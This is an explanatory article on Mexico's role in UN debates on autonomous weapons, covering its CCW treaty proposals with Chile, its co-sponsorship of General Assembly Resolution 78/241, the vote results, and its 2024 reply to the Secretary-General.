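# Mexico's co-sponsorship of UN General Assembly Resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons

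## Autonomous weapons at the UN and Mexico's case for a treaty, 2013 to 2022

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify, because a person chooses its target. UN documents often add the word "lethal" and shorten the name to LAWS, or SALAS in Spanish. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/241, its first resolution on such weapons. Mexico was one of the 27 states that introduced the draft. By then it had been asking for a treaty for more than seven years, mostly in Geneva.

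The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its member states, called High Contracting Parties, can add protocols on particular weapons, and in 1995 they banned blinding lasers before these came into use. They decide by consensus, so one objector can block any result. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014) noted that a single refusal could have stopped even the November 2013 decision to discuss autonomous weapons. Mary Wareham coordinated the non-governmental campaign for a ban, and her reports summarise what each delegation said.

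Each UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. A resolution needs a majority of those voting, or two thirds if the question counts as an important one. Drafts on disarmament go first to the First Committee, on which all members sit. The UN Charter lets the Assembly make recommendations on disarmament, so a resolution does not oblige any state to give up or restrict a weapon, even a state that voted for it. The Assembly can still ask the Secretary-General for a report, convene meetings or open treaty negotiations. A resulting treaty, or "legally binding instrument", would bind the states that join it.

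A co-sponsor is a state that puts its name to a draft resolution, either when it is submitted or later. Co-sponsoring signals that the state backs the text and wants others to vote for it, but it creates no legal duty and does not commit the state to joining any treaty that may follow. It is therefore good evidence of a government's general direction, but Mexico's own statements and papers are a better source for its detailed views.

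### From a warning to a call for a treaty

Mexico spoke in the first UN debate on autonomous weapons, held at the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report that asked states to declare national moratoria on aspects of these weapons, and Mexico was among the 20 states that responded. Its delegation warned that the weapons "might decide arbitrarily on the life and death of human beings", according to a 2020 survey of country positions by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch. The objection rested on human rights law, which forbids arbitrary killing in peace as well as in war, and Mexico has maintained it since.

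At the first CCW meeting on the subject, in May 2014, Mexico added arguments from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It doubted that the weapons could respect the principle of distinction, the duty to tell combatants and military targets from civilians. It also invoked the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty rule covers a case. Mexico said new technologies had to comply with those principles too. It asked for "a significant level of human control" over the use of force. This was an early form of the demand for meaningful human control, which means enough human understanding, judgement and supervision over each use of force.

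Mexico wanted further discussion but did not yet ask for a ban. Like Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, it wanted the discussion to take place in other suitable forums as well as in the CCW. Wareham lists Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan as the five delegations that asked for a ban that week.

Mexico called for a treaty on 13 April 2016, at the third CCW meeting. It announced that it favoured "the negotiation of a legally-binding instrument to preemptively ban fully autonomous weapons", according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2016). Human Rights Watch quotes the same sentence and cites Mexico's written statement of that day. The date also agrees with *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020), a chronological list by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that Wareham coordinated, in which Mexico is the twelfth state to call for a ban. The coalition wanted a long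 list and is unlikely to have overlooked an earlier Mexican call, so April 2016 is a fairly safe starting point.

Mexico called the proposal preventive, since the weapons did not exist yet. It also told the CCW meeting that the negotiations "should not necessarily be done through CCW". The French article *Diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2016) reports that non-governmental groups at the same meeting suspected some states of keeping the subject in the CCW for as long as possible because the consensus rule gave them some control over it. States had moved negotiations out of the CCW before. When the CCW parties produced only a weak protocol on landmines in 1996, Canada started separate negotiations that led to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after another CCW failure in 2006, and a convention followed in 2008. Wareham cites both cases as a route to a ban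 if the CCW fails again.

The subject stayed with the CCW for the time being. Its parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which replaced the informal meetings in 2017, and by 2019 they had endorsed 11 guiding principles that largely restated existing law. In September 2020 Mexico and eight other states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg and New Zealand) made a joint submission to the Group on human control. In the debate Mexico spoke of control over the use of force, while most delegations that addressed the point spoke of control over weapons systems. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) explains that a rule about the use of force governs conduct, so its drafters do not have to foresee every future machine, and it can cover police operations as well as war.

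A dissenting state can delay much of this forum's work. Russia stayed away from the September session, which was held partly online because of the pandemic, and afterwards insisted that the session had "no official status". The dispute contributed to a last-minute postponement of the CCW's annual meeting, and the parties did not agree on their programme for 2021 until that April.

In June 2021 Brazil, Chile and Mexico submitted a paper, "Elements for a Future Normative Framework Conducive to a Legally Binding Instrument". Human Rights Watch counted it among several proposals that were stronger and more specific than those of the previous September. The three governments formally introduced it on 5 August 2021. The Group had a mandate to agree on recommendations by the end of that year but did not do so.

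### The Chile–Mexico paper of August 2022

In 2022, Chile and Mexico reworked the 2021 text, this time without Brazil, into *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument*. It is the fullest statement of Mexico's position before the General Assembly took up the subject. In 2016, Mexico had proposed banning fully autonomous weapons outright. The 2022 draft instead bans some weapons with autonomous functions and regulates the rest, an approach diplomats call "prohibitions and regulations".

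The two governments aim to preserve meaningful human control, which they see as already implicitly required by the main rules of humanitarian law: distinction, proportionality (which bars attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain), precautions in attack and military necessity. They treat ethics as a separate matter, since an act can be legal and still be wrong. They also fear that the weapons will make wars easier to start and quicker to escalate. Among other examples, they cite a UN disability expert's 2021 warning that a weapon directed by artificial intelligence might misidentify a disabled person's assistive device as a threat.

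They give four reasons for a binding instrument. First, existing law still applies but is insufficient because it was written for human judgement, so it needs clarifying and strengthening. Second, humanitarian law traditionally deals with the use of weapons, but autonomy raises problems throughout a weapon's life, from development onwards. Third, national measures alone would differ between countries and leave no common standard. Fourth, the CCW exists to develop the law on weapons that may prove excessively injurious or indiscriminate, and weapons with autonomous functions have that potential. Here Mexico placed the treaty within the CCW, although in 2016 it had said that negotiations need not take place there.

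The draft then sets out three prohibitions, each covering development as well as use:

- weapons with autonomous functions that humans cannot control;
- weapons with autonomous functions that cannot comply with humanitarian law, because nobody can direct them at a specific military objective, because they cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or because nobody can limit their effects as the law requires;
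- weapons with autonomous functions whose effects humans cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

The prohibition on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law adds the least, because existing law already bars armies from using such weapons, autonomous or not. The draft's main additions are the tests of control and understanding. Both are open to dispute because the draft does not define how much control is enough or how good a prediction must be.

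If a weapon passes these tests, its human operator must be certain that it works within adequate limits of place and time, and that it identifies, selects and engages targets reliably and predictably. The operator must also know the situation well enough to approve the context in which the weapon operates. The weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters without human validation. A human must supervise the weapon constantly and be able to interrupt it and switch it off, and the operator must check that any automatic shut-off works as intended.

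Under the accountability clause, states "should" ensure that they can investigate, prosecute and punish violations, so that individuals are held accountable. This wording is softer than the "shall" used in the prohibitions. Commanders and operators are responsible for ensuring that they can meet their legal obligations when they deploy such a weapon.

The Chile–Mexico draft also covers the legal review of weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Under the draft, reviewers would evaluate the weapon's reliability and predictability, and whether its user can confine its effects to military objectives and control them in time and space. They would also confirm its intended use and the limits on its tasks and types of target. If there might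 be "less than full certainty" on any of these, they should refuse authorization. A reviewer who applied this standard literally would approve few weapons of any kind. The United States had asked in 2016 that a weapon with autonomous functions be "sufficiently predictable and reliable", which leaves the reviewer to decide how much doubt is tolerable.

To illustrate the tests, suppose an army has a small explosive drone that circles for up to 30 minutes over an area its crew has marked on a map. Onboard software compares the camera's images with stored images of military radar vehicles, and the drone dives on the first match without a further signal from the crew. This drone is an autonomous weapons system under the definition above.

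The draft would not necessarily ban the drone. The drone is open to human control if the crew can call it off by radio, but probably not if they have no way to stop it. If the software cannot tell a military radar from a civilian weather radar, the crew cannot direct the drone at a specific military objective, and it fails the test of humanitarian law. Software that engineers have finalized and tested, with known error rates, might count as sufficiently understood, but software that keeps adjusting itself in flight very likely would not.

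If the drone passes, its crew must find out what else is in the marked area, prevent the drone from widening its own search, watch it throughout and confirm that the 30-minute shut-off works. If it destroys a weather station and kills a technician, the state needs the means to investigate the operator and the commander. Reviewers who follow the precautionary rule would have to refuse to authorize the drone for use in a town if the army has tested it only in open desert.

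The hardest case is when the enemy jams the radio link, because constant supervision then ends and the draft makes no exception. According to Wareham, the French chair of the 2014 meeting had already asked how a supervised weapon should behave when communications break down. The weapon could shut off when it loses the signal, but an army that wants autonomy so that its weapons keep working under jamming would then lose much of that benefit.

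Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty to prohibit any autonomous weapon that targets people. Chile and Mexico's draft includes no such ban, so a version of the drone that targeted soldiers instead of vehicles would face the same tests as the original.

Mexico also signed a more cautious paper of the same date, Argentina and 22 other states' *Working paper* (2022). The signatories included European states such as Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Switzerland, as well as Nigeria, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. They expressed "deep disappointment" at the Group's failure in 2021 and warned that the CCW would remain a viable forum only if its talks produced substantive results. They undertook to work towards prohibiting weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements, and towards limiting the rest, for instance by type of target and by duration, area and scale of use.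 This follows the structure of the Chile–Mexico draft, but the joint paper uses the phrase "rules, limits and other measures" instead of "legally binding instrument". The looser wording was acceptable to Switzerland, which had called a ban premature in 2016. Signing the joint paper therefore did not commit the other 21 states to Chile and Mexico's explicit demand for a treaty.

### Whether existing law is enough

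Throughout these years the main argument against a treaty was that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey took this view in 2016. France thought it premature to discuss a preventive ban when the law already supplied the relevant standard. Britain argued that no ban was necessary so long as states ensured that a weapon "can be used lawfully before being sanctioned for use". It placed responsibility on the human operator and up the chain of command. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia maintained that restrictions in existing law "fully cover" weapons with a high degree of autonomy.

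The argument is strong because the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants applies whatever weapon an army chooses, and a machine that cannot meet it is unlawful even without a new treaty. Britain added that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define". But Gro Nystuen, a Norwegian expert who addressed the 2016 meeting, observed that negotiators usually settle definitions at the end of treaty talks, and that not every weapons treaty defines its subject exhaustively. The Chile–Mexico draft avoids the problem by regulating "autonomous functionalities" and leaving the fully autonomous weapon undefined.

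Chile and Mexico replied that the drafters of the basic rules of international humanitarian law assumed humans would make the value judgements, and would make them "at the moment of the application of force". Proportionality is the clearest case. Someone has to weigh expected civilian deaths against expected military gain, and the balance can change in the minutes between launch and impact, for example if a school bus stops beside the radar vehicle. Norway had made a similar point in 2016, when it noted that many core rules presume human judgement, and Brazil had said that Additional Protocol I read as though it had been written with human actions in mind.

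Defenders of existing law can accept all this and still disagree, because they can place the human judgement earlier. The United States said in 2014 that weapons "don't make decisions", since people set the criteria and the machine matches its inputs against them. The Netherlands supported meaningful human control, but considered control at the programming stage, before deployment, sufficient. The disagreement is largely about when a human has to judge. Existing law is probably adequate if a judgement made hours before the strike is good enough. But if the law requires a judgement close to the strike itself, many autonomous weapons would break it, and Mexico has a strong case for writing the requirement down.

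If humanitarian law already implies a requirement of meaningful human control, as the 2022 paper holds, it is not obvious why Mexico considers that law insufficient. The best answer is that an implied rule helps little when powerful states deny it. Russia argued in November 2019 that "human control" was a subjective notion and irrelevant to the discussion. A treaty would settle whether human control is required, at least among the states that joined it.

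The British argument relies heavily on national weapons reviews, which are a weaker support than they look. India pointed out in 2016 that not all states conduct them. China saw some value in them but also found them deficient as "unilateral self-discipline mechanisms". A state that reviews its own weapons in private gives others little reason for confidence, which supports Chile and Mexico's call for a common standard.

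Opponents of a ban also argued that autonomous weapons could save lives. The United States cited greater precision and fewer civilian casualties as possible benefits of autonomy, and Israel spoke of humanitarian advantages. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin told the 2014 meeting that properly developed machines could behave more ethically than human soldiers, though he wanted them kept out of service until they could comply with humanitarian law. Chile and Mexico barely address this argument. They call it "highly questionable" whether such weapons can comply with the law in the confusion of war, but better machines might one day remove that doubt. Their ethical objection, that humans should keep the decision over life and death, would apply however much the technology improved.

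The defenders of existing law and the supporters of a new treaty did not persuade each other. In March 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 30 states in favour of a ban and eight firmly opposed to a new treaty: Australia, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Because the Geneva talks required consensus, any one of the eight could have blocked the Chile–Mexico draft there. In October 2022, two months after the draft appeared, 70 states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly, where a single state cannot block a decision.

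## Resolution 78/241 and Mexico's sponsorship, 2023

When Austria's delegate Alexander Kmentt presented a draft resolution to the First Committee in 2023, he recalled that seventy states from all regions had expressed "the urgent need to address the risks and challenges" of autonomous weapons in a joint statement in October 2022. He said the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva had done important work on regulating these weapons but had not yet turned it into an outcome document. His speech is in the United Nations' verbatim record, *First Committee 18th meeting* (2023).

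Between the two sessions, Costa Rica hosted a conference for Latin America and the Caribbean on 23 and 24 February 2023, and the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Trinidad and Tobago hosted others. By October, 100 states had declared support for negotiating new international law on autonomous weapons, according to Ray Acheson's editorial *Breaking the Mythical Chains of Inevitability* (2023) for the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. The UN Secretary-General had also asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026, and repeated the appeal on 5 October with the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

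Given its earlier record, Mexico probably joined the 2022 statement and attended the Costa Rica conference. However, Kmentt did not name the 70 states, and the resolution mentions the conference without listing who attended or what they said.

### Mexico's part in the draft

Mexico was in the group preparing the resolution before Austria submitted it. On 7 October, Acheson named Mexico as one of 11 states working on a text. Acheson also quotes the Mexican delegation, which warned in the Committee's opening debate of "increasing automatization and possible loss of human control over weapons". Austria submitted the draft on 11 October, and the UN issued it the next day as document A/C.1/78/L.56.

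The catalogue record of the draft, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), lists 27 states as its original sponsors. Sixteen were European, four were from Latin America and the Caribbean (Mexico, Costa Rica, Ecuador and Trinidad and Tobago), and the others included Sierra Leone, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and New Zealand. Sixteen more states joined later, bringing the total to 43. Brazil and Chile, Mexico's partners in its Geneva treaty papers, voted for the draft but did not sponsor it. No permanent member of the Security Council sponsored it either.

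Mexico explained its sponsorship on 23 October, in the First Committee's debate on conventional weapons. Its delegate, Mr. Sánchez Kiesslich, called for the Committee to become a forum for examining in depth how emerging technologies relate to international law, particularly human rights and humanitarian law. For that reason, he said, Mexico was "proud to be part of a cross-regional core group" submitting the draft. He added that technological advances must not lead to a loss of human control over "the instruments of war". He did not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons, although Mexico had been asking for one since 2016.

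General statements on the conventional weapons drafts ended on 31 October, the day before the vote. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023) lists only Austria's general statement on L.56 and does not list Mexico among the states that explained their votes on it. Mexico's silence was not unusual, because sponsors do not normally explain votes on their own texts. On 1 November the Chair interrupted Germany for trying to explain its vote on a different draft, which it had sponsored.

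Mexico was therefore an early co-author, while Austria led. Kmentt told the Committee that a cross-regional group of sponsors had developed the text, but neither he nor Sánchez Kiesslich said which wording, if any, came from Mexico.

### The text

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) is less than two pages long. Nine preambular paragraphs give the Assembly's reasons, and four numbered paragraphs contain its requests and decisions.

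The Assembly affirms in the first preambular paragraph that international law, in particular the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons systems. This leaves open whether existing law is sufficient, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept it. The reference to human rights law matches an argument Mexico had made since 2013.

The second paragraph concerns the benefits of new technologies, which "could, inter alia, help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances". The third covers the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical challenges of military uses of artificial intelligence and autonomy. In the fourth, the Assembly expresses concern about global security and regional stability, citing the dangers of an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons, including to non-state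 armed groups.

The fifth paragraph welcomes the "ongoing and valuable work" of the Geneva group, its "significant progress" and the proposals before it. The remaining four acknowledge work done elsewhere:

- a Human Rights Council resolution of October 2022 on new military technologies, which the Council had adopted by consensus;
- the four conferences of 2023, Costa Rica's among them;
- the contributions of UN bodies, regional organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, academia and industry;
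- the Secretary-General's efforts in his New Agenda for Peace, though the Assembly left out his 2026 deadline for a treaty.

In the first numbered paragraph, the Assembly stresses an "urgent need" to address the concerns about autonomous weapons, "in particular through" the Group of Governmental Experts. In the second, it asks the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states on lethal autonomous weapons systems, including on "the role of humans in the use of force". It also asks him to submit a substantive report to its next session, with the states' views in an annex, "for further discussion by Member States". In the third, it asks him to invite views from international and regional organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, and to include them in the annex. In the fourth, it puts lethal autonomous weapons systems on the provisional agenda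 of the next session.

The resolution gave Mexico a worldwide consultation and a place on the Assembly's agenda for the following year, but it bans nothing and opens no negotiations. It does not define an autonomous weapon or set how much control a human must keep. An army could keep building and using the radar-hunting drone described earlier without going against the text. The resolution omits the prohibitions and regulations that Chile and Mexico had drafted in 2022, as well as the phrase "meaningful human control".

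### The votes

The First Committee adopted the draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) contains the roll calls and explanations of vote.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Niger, which had voted no in the Committee, abstained. Madagascar and South Sudan, which had voted yes in the Committee, also abstained. Mexico voted yes both times.

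Yes votes fell from 164 in the Committee in November to 152 in the Assembly in December, mostly because more states did not vote. Sixteen states did not vote in the Committee and 26 did not vote in the Assembly, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). Thirteen states that had voted yes in the Committee did not vote in the Assembly, and two others switched from yes to abstaining. Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles, which had not voted in the Committee, voted yes in the Assembly.

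Not voting was not a sign of opposition. Five of the resolution's sponsors cast no vote in the Assembly: Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Belize, Fiji and Sierra Leone. By Reaching Critical Will's figures, the number of states voting or abstaining also fell on some unrelated drafts, by nine on one about verifying nuclear disarmament and by ten on one about victims of nuclear weapons, though it rose by ten on one about cluster munitions. Only Madagascar and South Sudan showed any sign of weaker support, and neither changed its vote to no.

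States also asked for separate votes on 11 of the 13 paragraphs, all except the second preambular paragraph, about the benefits of technology, and the fifth, which praises the Geneva group. The totals below show votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Paragraph | Subject | First Committee | General Assembly | Against in the Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble 1 | International law applies | 148–1–12 | 139–1–12 | India |
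| Preamble 3 | Humanitarian, legal and other challenges | 151–0–11 | 139–0–12 | None |
| Preamble 4 | Arms race, stability, proliferation | 149–1–13 | 137–1–14 | India |
| Preamble 6 | Human Rights Council resolution | 148–5–8 | 137–5–9 | Belarus, India, Mali, North Korea, Russia |
| Preamble 7 | Conferences of 2023 | 147–4–11 | 136–4–12 | Belarus, Mali, North Korea, Russia |
| Preamble 8 | Contributions of organisations and industry | 152–0–12 | 140–0–13 | None |
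| Preamble 9 | Secretary-General's efforts | 152–0–13 | 138–0–14 | None |
| Paragraph 1 | Urgent need to act, in particular in Geneva | 154–0–12 | 140–0–13 | None |
| Paragraph 2 | States' views and the report | 150–0–16 | 139–0–14 | None |
| Paragraph 3 | Views of other organisations | 152–3–9 | 139–3–10 | Belarus, Mali, Russia |
| Paragraph 4 | Agenda item for the next session | 154–3–9 | 140–3–10 | Belarus, Mali, Russia |

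In the Committee, Mexico voted for all of these paragraphs. The request for a report drew the most abstentions there. South Africa abstained on it because the CCW's members had already given their views and the report would be expensive, but it supported the resolution as a whole. The United Arab Emirates voted for all four numbered paragraphs but abstained on the whole text.

### Whether New York duplicates Geneva

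The most common objection was that the Assembly would duplicate or weaken the Geneva talks. Russia called the Group of Governmental Experts "the only and best forum" and accused the sponsors of trying to undermine it. Its delegate argued that the Group already included all the key states working on these weapons and balanced humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. India complained that parallel mandates duplicated "efforts and resources". China, Israel and Turkey, which abstained, also feared damage to the Geneva process.

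The sponsors replied that they wanted to help the Group. Kmentt said the draft would give "renewed impetus" to its work, and Germany, which had backed the draft from the start, hoped it would revitalise the talks. The resolution's wording supports their account, since the Assembly praised the Group and named it as the main channel for action. Turkey acknowledged that the sponsors had amended the draft to emphasise the CCW's role. Poland considered the CCW the most appropriate forum and was satisfied with the draft's link to it.

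Russia nevertheless had some grounds for suspicion. The report was to go to the Assembly for further discussion under a new agenda item. Mexico wanted the First Committee to consider the subject in depth, which went further than Kmentt's assurance that the draft would assist the work in Geneva. Egypt, another supporter, wanted the UN Disarmament Commission to take up the subject as well, and blamed the Group's minimal progress on states that believed they could keep "absolute dominance" in the technology.

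A discussion in New York could also include states that had not joined the CCW, as Indonesia pointed out. Singapore, for example, deposited its accession in September 2023 and did not become a party until early 2024. The advantage was limited because the Geneva group was already fairly open. Brazil, which had chaired the group in 2022 and 2023, noted that observer states, the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations took an active part. Brazil still voted yes because it thought the group might benefit from "fresher views coming from a wider audience".

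The bigger difference between the forums is that the CCW decides by consensus and the General Assembly by vote. Russia wanted the work to continue by consensus, but it could not block the resolution in the Assembly. The argument that Assembly work would duplicate the CCW's is a fair warning about cost and divided attention, but a weak reason to confine the work to one forum after years without a treaty. The resolution did not require states to choose between the forums. Reaching Critical Will reported that at a CCW meeting after the Committee's vote, the European Union and Guatemala welcomed the resolution and supported further work in the CCW.

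### Scope, human rights and the benefits of autonomy

India, China and Israel also objected to the treatment of the word "lethal". The word appears in the title, in the request for states' views and in the new agenda item, but the paragraphs on international law and on the urgent need for action refer only to "autonomous weapons systems". China considered the two terms different concepts. Israel warned that dropping lethality would broaden the debate and slow it down. India added that states had not agreed on concepts such as "regional stability", and voted against the paragraph containing that phrase.

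The critics were right that the wording is inconsistent. The broader term could cover a weapon designed to destroy equipment rather than kill people. The difference would matter a great deal in a treaty, where it would decide which weapons the rules covered. It matters less in a request for opinions, and the request itself uses the narrower term. Iran's complaint that the draft did not clearly define lethal autonomous weapons also matters less for such a request, because states could propose definitions in their submissions.

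Iran also thought human rights did not belong in a First Committee text. It objected to the paragraph on conferences because one of them, which it did not name, had deliberately excluded some UN members. It also wanted the Geneva group to concentrate on the CCW's members. The Assembly only "noted" that the Human Rights Council had adopted its resolution, and it acknowledged the conferences without endorsing their conclusions. Mexico, unlike Iran, had made human rights law part of its reason for sponsoring the draft.

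Russia found the text one-sided. In its view, autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators and were useful against terrorism and mines, and the draft ignored these benefits while giving undue weight to human rights and ethics. The second preambular paragraph partly answers this complaint by recognising that new technologies in general might protect civilians. However, the Assembly did not credit autonomous weapons themselves with any benefit, so the complaint has some substance. States that shared Russia's view could still put it to the Secretary-General, who had to reflect "the full range of views received".

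### The conditions attached to an American yes

The United States voted for the resolution, although it thought parts of the text "could be further refined". It expected the Secretary-General's report to contribute to the Geneva talks and asked that the report be balanced and aimed at progress by consensus. It opposed "the creation of a parallel process" and any other effort that would undermine the Group's central role. The resolution set up no new negotiating body, so it avoided that objection for the time being.

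The United States also said it was too early to negotiate a treaty. It preferred the draft articles it had submitted in Geneva in March 2023 with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea. These would clarify how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and set out measures to implement it. The United States held that states had to finish that work before they could responsibly negotiate a treaty. Australia took the same position and, like the United States, voted for the resolution.

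The large majority is therefore poor evidence of support for the treaty Mexico wanted. Five of the eight states that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had counted as firm opponents of a new treaty in 2020 voted for the resolution: Australia, Britain, France, South Korea and the United States. China abstained but told the Committee it supported negotiating a ban on fully autonomous weapons once "the conditions are right".

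## The follow-up of 2024

States that voted for Resolution 78/241 could hold very different views on a treaty, but the report the Assembly had requested gave governments a reason to put those views in writing. The UN's disarmament office asked for them on 1 February 2024. Mexico replied on 24 May, one day before the cut-off for the report's annexes. The report is dated 1 July, and the UN released it on 6 August, according to *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024).

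The United Nations' Spanish edition, *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2024), contains Mexico's reply in the original language. Mexico also joined a reply by 22 Latin American and Iberian states, but its national reply is the better guide to its position because no other government had to agree to the wording.

### Mexico's reply to the Secretary-General

Mexico again asked for a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. It argued that treaties create a commitment and certainty that other instruments lack, prevent a patchwork of national rules, and are the only way for all states to take part as equals. The equality argument is the weakest, since every UN member already has a vote on Assembly resolutions.

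The concerns were largely familiar: machines making life-and-death decisions, a lower threshold for using force, unintended wars, escalation and an arms race. Mexico added that without human control, technical indicators would replace the human judgement of context needed to decide whether an attack is lawful. It again invoked the Martens Clause and maintained that only people can apply it.

Mexico held that states could make progress without agreeing on a definition of autonomous weapons. It argued that too precise a definition might miss future weapons and a vague one would leave grey areas. Mexico cited the wording Christof Heyns used in 2013, which is close to the definition given earlier. It named three essential elements: independent decision-making in selecting and attacking targets, the use of artificial intelligence in those functions, and limited or no human control. It rejected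 the word "lethal" because international law does not use the term.

These elements could make the definition too narrow for the rules Mexico wanted. The radar-hunting drone described earlier meets Heyns's wording, but if its software matches images by fixed rules, its owner could argue that it uses no artificial intelligence and is therefore exempt. A drone closely supervised by its crew might also fall outside the definition, although Mexico wanted to regulate such weapons. The 2022 draft with Chile avoided both problems by covering any weapon with autonomous functions.

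Mexico wanted to ban autonomous weapons that by their nature cannot comply with humanitarian law, or that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It listed weapons that:

- do not ensure the distinction between military and civilian objects, between combatants and civilians, or between active combatants and those out of action;
- cannot determine whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm for the expected military advantage;
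- have no mechanism for cancelling or suspending an attack once it is clear that the target is not military or has special protection;
- cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

The 2022 draft had a separate ban on weapons that humans cannot control. Mexico's list has no such item, although the cancellation mechanism partly addresses the same concern. Read literally, the item on excessive civilian harm is stricter than the 2022 text, because the weapon itself would have to judge proportionality. That would contradict Mexico's argument that people should make such judgements. Mexico probably meant that a weapon must allow its users to make the assessment.

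Mexico's requirements for human control are almost unchanged from 2022, but it added that the human decision must be substantive and not just nominal. An operator who approves all the software's proposed targets without examining them would presumably fail this test. The reply does not resolve the problem of a jammed radio link.

Mexico also wrote more about responsibility than in 2022. It said that people could not transfer responsibility to machines, that commanders could face criminal liability, and that the state would answer for the conduct of its armed forces. However, Mexico left out the detailed rules on weapons reviews, including the duty to refuse authorisation where there was less than full certainty. It again did not ask for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

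Mexico repeated that humanitarian law already implies meaningful human control, and concluded that states need to define the extent of that control. This explains more clearly than the 2022 paper did why an implied duty needs a treaty.

The largest change concerned the forum. In 2022 Mexico and Chile had placed the treaty within the CCW, but in 2024 Mexico did not mention the CCW. It explained that it had promoted and co-sponsored Resolution 78/241 because the Assembly has almost universal membership, discussions were scattered across several forums, and the subject needed visibility. It expected the process to let the Assembly guide international handling of the issue and to spur the negotiation and adoption of rules. Mexico did not name the Assembly as the place for treaty negotiations.

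Chile, by contrast, considered the CCW the most appropriate framework and supported an additional protocol to it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). Brazil supported the Geneva talks but wanted states to explore every avenue. Automated Decision Research, which monitors state positions for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counted 58 replies from states, groups of states and regional organisations. Of these, 35 clearly supported negotiating a treaty, and 27 treated the CCW as the preferable or appropriate forum. Governments that wanted a treaty therefore did not necessarily want to negotiate it in New York.

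### The Vienna conference and the call for a treaty by 2026

In April 2024 Austria hosted "Humanity at the Crossroads", an international conference in Vienna on regulating autonomous weapons. In its reply to the Secretary-General, Mexico endorsed the chair's final report but did not describe what its own delegates had said at the conference. It also reaffirmed its support for the communiqué of the 2023 Costa Rica conference.

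Automated Decision Research reports that 32 states had endorsed the Vienna chair's summary by August. The Austrian chair affirmed a strong commitment to work urgently for "an international legal instrument to regulate autonomous weapons systems". The chair also called the targeting of people "a most pressing ethical issue", which went further than Mexico's list of prohibitions.

In the conclusions of his report, Secretary-General António Guterres called machines with the power and discretion to kill people politically unacceptable and morally repugnant, and said international law should prohibit them. He repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. The treaty would ban lethal autonomous weapons systems that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons. Mexico had endorsed this call in its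 reply.

Guterres's formula joins the two conditions with "and", so a government could argue that the ban does not cover a weapon that lacks human control but can be used lawfully. His separate statement that machines must not autonomously target people suggests that he wanted a broader ban.

These were Guterres's own conclusions. In his summary of the replies, he recorded that several states considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. Another view was that states first needed a common understanding of how that law applied. He urged the CCW's parties to complete the mandate of the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva as soon as possible, and asked other states to attend as observers and consider joining the treaty. He also encouraged the Assembly to continue its work and suggested informal consultations on the issues in his report.

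### Resolution 79/62

*Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, a commentary on Guterres's report, called on the 27 states that had tabled the 2023 draft to propose treaty negotiations in October 2024. Only about half of them tabled the next draft, which did not open negotiations.

The UN General Assembly's record of draft A/C.1/79/L.77, dated 18 October 2024, lists 16 sponsors: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Ireland, Kiribati, Liechtenstein, Malta, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka, Switzerland and Trinidad and Tobago. Brazil and Guatemala were not among the original sponsors in 2023. The states that dropped off the list included Cabo Verde, Croatia, Ecuador, Germany, Hungary, Iceland, Italy, Kazakhstan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and North Macedonia. All eleven still voted for the resolution in the Assembly. Twelve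 more states, including Croatia and Ecuador, signed on later, bringing the total to 28, compared with 43 in 2023.

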